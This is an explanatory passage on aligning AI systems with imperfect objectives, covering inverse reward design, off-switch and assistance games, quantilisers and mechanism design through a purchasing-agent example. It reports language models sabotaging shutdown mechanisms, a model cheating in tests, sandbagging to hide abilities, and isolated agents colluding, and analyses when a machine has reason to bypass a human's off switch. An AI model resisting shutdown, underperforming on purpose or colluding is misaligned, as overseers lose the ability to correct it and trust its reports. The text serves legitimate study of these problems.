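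Incomplete preferences don't have to be exploitable either. Suppose the manufacturer has no preference between Birch and its partner of twenty years. It might give up the partner's offer of a €100 discount for Birch, then swap Birch for the partner without the discount. It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, a simple rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. It would then refuse the second swap and lose nothing.

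The third claim is false because a utility function can describe any behaviour, for example by assigning 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else. To predict the machine's behaviour, an observer also needs to know what it is likely to value, for instance from how developers trained it.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Will AI avoid exploitation?* partly defends the old argument. A weak chess player may have no better way to predict a stronger one than to expect good moves, even though the stronger player makes mistakes. Similarly, people who can't find an AI system's weaknesses may do best to treat it as a maximiser. The reader admits that this is a little circular, because people first need to know the system's goal. The defence concerns how people should model a machine, and doesn't show that the machine must be a maximiser.

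Bales allows for a weaker version of the argument, in which AI systems approximately avoid exploitation where it is most likely, such as in their dealings with people and other agents. P4 is about these strategic settings, so competition may well remove the most damaging inconsistencies there. But consistency protects a machine only from schemes that exploit its own preferences, and as Harris points out, someone who knows more about the stock market can still take its money.

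## Treating the stated objective as evidence of what people want

A designer who can't write a complete objective can still choose how literally the machine takes the one they write. "Minimise price" is a poor description of what the manufacturer wants, but the manufacturer had a reason for writing it. A machine that infers that reason can learn about the manufacturer's preferences without treating the instruction as complete.

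### Inverse reward design

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the stated reward as an observation about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better it works, by the true reward, in the situations the designer had in mind. If w is a possible true reward and w̃ is the stated one,

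P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃; w))

Here V(w̃; w) is the average true reward, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

The last factor is the prior, meaning the probability the machine gave to w before it saw the instruction.

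Suppose the manufacturer wrote its instruction when Ashby and Birch were the only suppliers. It considered two instructions: "minimise price", which leads to Birch, and "minimise delays", which leads to Ashby. The purchasing agent thinks a late part may cost the manufacturer nothing, €20 or €100, and considers these equally likely at first. With β = 1 and costs in euros, the instruction to minimise price changes the probabilities as follows:

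| Cost of a late part | Probability after the instruction | Total cost with Ashby | With Birch | With Corran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 50% | €10.00 | €9.00 | €7.00 |
| €20 | 41% | €10.40 | €10.00 | €15.00 |
| €100 | 8% | €12.00 | €14.00 | €47.00 |

If a delay cost €100, Ashby would have been the better supplier, and the manufacturer would probably have written the other instruction. The agent can therefore nearly rule out a cost of €100. But it can't tell whether a delay costs nothing or €20, because Birch is the better choice either way. So when Corran offers cheap, unreliable parts, the agent still doesn't know whether delays matter.

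The last step is to plan under this uncertainty. An agent that minimised the average cost would buy from Birch here, but if it had started 90% sure that delays cost nothing, it would buy from Corran. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the plan with the best worst case over the possible rewards. An agent that does this picks Ashby, which can't cost more than €12. If a delay costs €20, the manufacturer pays 40 cents more per part than with Birch, but avoids the €5 it would lose with Corran.

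The calculation requires a list of the instructions the manufacturer might have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes the designer's options are known. In practice, designers rarely record the rewards they decided against.

### The lava example

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that optimises her reward as written may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design drives around the lava, because a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training map and so can't be ruled out.

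In a second version, the robot has two sensors that always agreed during training. One now mistakes lava for grass, and the other mistakes lava for the target. The cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

In simulations, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels for the terrain. A robot that optimised the stated reward directly could drive into lava that the classifier had mistaken for a target. Inverse reward design involved a harder inference, because it required finding a reward based on raw observations that explained behaviour planned from those labels, and estimating how uncertain that reward was. The designer was simulated, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the mistakes the method assumes.

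Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. A more serious limit is that the prior must include something close to the true reward. None of the three possible rewards in the purchasing example gives any value to supplier relations, so caution about delays would not stop the agent from offending an old partner.

A competitor can also profit from the agent's caution. If a new supplier offers excellent parts made of an unfamiliar alloy, the agent may avoid them, which lets Birch charge more without losing the order. Suppliers would find it harder to corrupt the agent's evidence about preferences, because it consists of the manufacturer's instruction and the market the manufacturer had in mind.

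### Assistance games

Inverse reward design interprets an instruction the designer has already given, whereas in an assistance game the machine can keep learning what the human wants. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a description θ of what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a prior over it. Both try to maximise expected total reward.

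*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds a third principle to the two described earlier, namely that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. It also notes that the human in an assistance game may act differently because the machine is present, for example by trying to teach it. The machine will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know, much as unmentioned attributes are held fixed in the omitted-attribute model.

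### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple game of this kind. A machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth

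0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 20 = 1

Switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 · 10 = 7. The machine defers because her decision contains information that raises the expected result by 6, not because a separate rule tells it to obey.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a machine, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the machine thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad.

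Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Deferring is then worth

0.7 · (1 − q) · 10 − 0.3 · q · 20 = 7 − 13q

This exceeds 1 only when q is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If she errs more often than that, ignoring her serves her better by the machine's estimate.

People may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β now means more mistakes. With β = 10, she wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 4.4.

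### How deference fades

The machine's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more certain. The next table changes only the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring is still better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
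| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine's certainty about what people want may be unjustified, and the machine couldn't distinguish this from justified certainty.

Making the machine permanently unsure isn't a good solution either, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence supports is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. They assume that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about its objective. If the machine could learn from other sources, it might disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself.

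### Priors that exclude the true preferences

Suppose the machine's prior assigns zero probability to the action being worth −20. It then values acting at 10 and deferring at 10 · (1 − q), so it will ignore the human if there is even a tiny chance that she makes a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have this effect. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action whatever the human tells it. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the result for the human is −50. Those cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

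If the code forces the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can get an average of 0.9. But the machine may avoid the situation in which she can give that instruction. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down also fails, because it then shuts down even when its reward function is correct. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component, because designers can't count on getting the whole prior and reward function right.

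A machine can also be impossible to correct when its prior does include the truth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the next block has to go on the side. For shape B, it can go on the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if she were alone and picks at random between equally good moves. If it first gives A a probability of b and then sees her put a block on the side, its new probability is

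b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot continues to build B. Putting a block on top would only make the robot more confident in B. So if the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of B, the person has no move that will get it to build A.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects its user to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to make that clear, so a block on the side now indicates A. They prove that this removes all uncertainty in one step for a certain class of games, and tested it on a simple block-building task. The remedy also makes the robot respond more strongly to each action, which would help an impostor as much as the real user.

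### What the human cannot see

The human in the original off-switch game knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. A machine has obtained code for deleting some files, and only the machine knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

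| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a machine with exactly the right objective can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human.

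If the machine could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision correctly and get an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that the machine may defer less when the human knows more, or when the two gain a limited way to communicate. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a related problem, in which the machine's actions make the human's observations less informative.

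### Several people with different preferences

Most assistance games have only one human. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one person and −4 to another, and the machine counts both equally. The total is 6, but if the second person controls the off switch, she will stop the action. She judges her own interests correctly, but her decision lowers the total, as an error would, so a machine that maximises the total has a reason to bypass her.

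*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists how to weigh different people's preferences against each other as an open problem. It isn't clear how to compare the strength of those preferences, or how to treat a wish to harm others or to be better off than them. Giving the machine more data about each person wouldn't settle these questions.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five criteria for a corrigible machine, roughly one that lets people correct it or shut it down. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain class, which includes environments where the machine can tamper with its own rewards. It proposes separate rewards ranked in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can make up for a safety failure.

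Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give shutdown instructions strict priority. They show that a person who must choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and will look irrational to the machine. Since the machine has less reason to defer to someone irrational, they want it to represent incomplete preferences directly.

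They also prove that when people make mistakes, a machine will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. An ordinary neural network that gives a single prediction doesn't do this. In the versions of the game they studied, the human had no incentive to lie to the machine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of this analysis, acknowledges that the analysis relies on a prior known to both players, which is unlikely in practice.

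Current models don't reliably accept shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models learned they would be shut down when they began their next task. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the system prompt, which normally overrides the user's instructions.

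### Assistance games at larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft and the assistant helps without seeing the plan.

A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the person's goal and next actions, and then plans with those predictions. With a simulated person, it built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that it learned from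 corrections, removing similar blocks after a person broke one or two wrong ones.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was close to the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the assistant with full RLHF, and nobody in the game tried to mislead it.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a list of things the user might mean and estimates how much the answer to a question would improve the result. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the trouble of answering. In the off-switch example, a question would be worth asking if the trouble to the human were less than 6.

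In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Other language models simulated the users, so the figures may not carry over to people. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they could reason for longer. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, also found that three models that process both images and text often failed to ask for clarification when they were unsure, even in simple tasks.

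### Opponents who reach the switch

A machine that takes its evidence from people can be misled by anyone who can imitate or influence them. If a rival controls the human's messages with probability r and always gives the wrong answer, deferring is worth 7 − 13r, the same as with a human who errs at that rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) includes a human who isn't always rational. Benavoli and colleagues consider it unrealistic that this human does the opposite of what is best for her. They are right about honest mistakes, but this behaviour matches that of a hostile intruder quite well.

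The rival may not need access to the messages. If it convinces the machine that the human is wrong more than 46% of the time, the machine will start to ignore her genuine instructions. Giving shutdown strict priority prevents this, but then one forged instruction is enough to stop the machine. Designers would have to prevent forgery with ordinary security measures, such as authenticating the person who gives the instruction.

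Deference also makes an agent's commitments less credible. The manufacturer gains if a supplier believes the manufacturer's agent will refuse any price above €6. If the supplier knows that a purchasing manager can override the agent, the supplier can hold out for a higher price and wait for the manager to give in.

### Quantilisers

Some designs allow for an imperfect score by limiting how strongly the machine optimises it. One is the quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the orders that experienced human buyers tend to place. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction f of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the original distribution.

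A quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/f times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it, the expected cost is therefore limited too:

E[cost with the quantiliser] ≤ (1/f) · E[cost with the trusted distribution]

If human buyers cause a €1 million accident once in 100,000 orders, the expected cost is €10 per order. A quantiliser that uses the best 10% of their orders has an expected cost of at most €100 per order. An agent that maximised the score might cause the accident every time.

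The table shows the trade-off in the earlier model where true value and error both follow a standard normal distribution.

| Fraction kept | Average true value | Highest expected cost, compared with the trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Equal |
| 10% | 1.24 | 10 times |
| 1% | 1.88 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 1,000 times |

Each step multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less value than the one before, so mild optimisation gives most of the benefit. The guarantee weakens if the machine quantilises each action in a plan separately. With f = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions could become up to ten billion times as likely. Designers can avoid this by quantilising over whole plans, but they then need a trusted distribution of such plans.

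### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

The KL penalty used in training language models has a similar purpose, but it limits an average instead of the increase in each probability. This let the policy in the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors make a huge error a billion times as likely while hardly diverging from the original. A quantiliser that keeps 10% could make that error at most ten times as likely.

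Penalties can be made stricter too. The work on correlated proxies recommends the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in probabilities:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

In the same example it would be about a million, so even a small penalty would rule the policy out. Stopping training early is a cruder way to stay near the original policy.

Both quantilisers and penalties depend on the trusted policy being safe, and opponents can make it less safe. Ashby's usual offers were harmless because Ashby kept spare stock. If it secretly gives up that stock, its offers still look like ones that experienced buyers used to accept, but they now do more harm. The quantiliser's bound still holds for the new offers, but only relative to human buyers who receive the same offers. It doesn't account for the possibility that Ashby would have kept its stock if people had been doing the buying.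 Choosing at random helps a little, because a supplier can't be sure that any particular offer will win.

### Written principles and judgement

Developers can also train a model on written principles and teach it to apply them with judgement. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Developers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers use its choices to train a reward model. In 2024, OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

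In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour and relies on the model's judgement, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions. A similar document for the purchasing agent would explain why the factory needs parts, how a delay affects the assembly line and why old suppliers matter. An agent that understood this could deal with a port strike that nobody had mentioned.

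These methods still use scores. Constitutional AI uses a reward model in its second stage, so a model can learn to get high scores from it instead of following the principles. The results so far are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly in METR's tests. Both developers train on written principles, along with much else, so principles alone can't explain the difference.

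Opponents can exploit both rules and judgement. A supplier who knows an exact rule can design an offer that barely satisfies it. An agent that relies on judgement is harder to predict, but a supplier might persuade it by inventing an emergency. A firm rule works better where commitment matters, as in the blackmail example.

### Mechanism design for AI systems

The approaches so far try to give the machine better aims or limit how it pursues them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (September 2026), Bergemann, Koh and Morris instead ask what to do with a machine whose preferences and abilities are unknown. They propose using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a desired result.

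In most of their examples, the right action θ depends on conditions the machine can learn about. The human's payoff from action a is −(a − θ)², and the machine's is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. Suppose the manufacturer's agent decides how many more or fewer parts than usual to order, and the right change averages zero. With a bias of 2, the agent always orders two parts too many, so the manufacturer's payoff is −4.

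If the manufacturer knew the bias, it could deduct 4 points from the agent's score for every extra part, and the agent would order the right number. If the manufacturer has to ask the agent about its bias, the agent has a reason to lie, because it gets an average payoff of −4 if it reports honestly but avoids the deduction and gets 0 if it claims to have no bias. The rewards therefore have to make it worthwhile for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the resulting instructions. Bergemann and colleagues work out when this is possible, including for agents that might lie first and then disobey.

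Their theory relies on the fact that a capable machine can pretend to be less capable, but a less capable one can't pass a test that is beyond it. Deliberately doing badly in tests of ability is called "sandbagging". If more capable models are also less biased, the designer can give more freedom to models that do well, and do as well as if they already knew each model's abilities and bias. If more capable models are more biased, testing doesn't help, because a capable model would hide its abilities to avoid restrictions, so the designer can do no better than to give every model the same set of permitted actions.

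Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak AI monitor that sets the rewards of a stronger system. The monitor can't observe θ and may be biased, but it can observe the stronger system's bias. They construct a set of reward schedules from which the monitor always picks one that leads the stronger system to the human's preferred action. The designer doesn't need to know the monitor's bias.

This approach gives more weight to strategic behaviour than the others do, because it assumes the machine itself will exploit any weakness in the rules. But the paper is preliminary and its examples are deliberately simple. The paper also assumes that an AI system behaves as if it had stable preferences and responds predictably to rewards. The agents in Vaid's experiments might not fit this assumption, since how often they cheated depended heavily on what they had just read.

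Another of its mechanisms scores each agent partly on what it reports about the others. In theory, this can bring about any outcome the designer wants if the agents have distinct beliefs about each other and rewards are free and unlimited. It would be vulnerable to agents that agree on their reports in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated even though they were supposed to be isolated.
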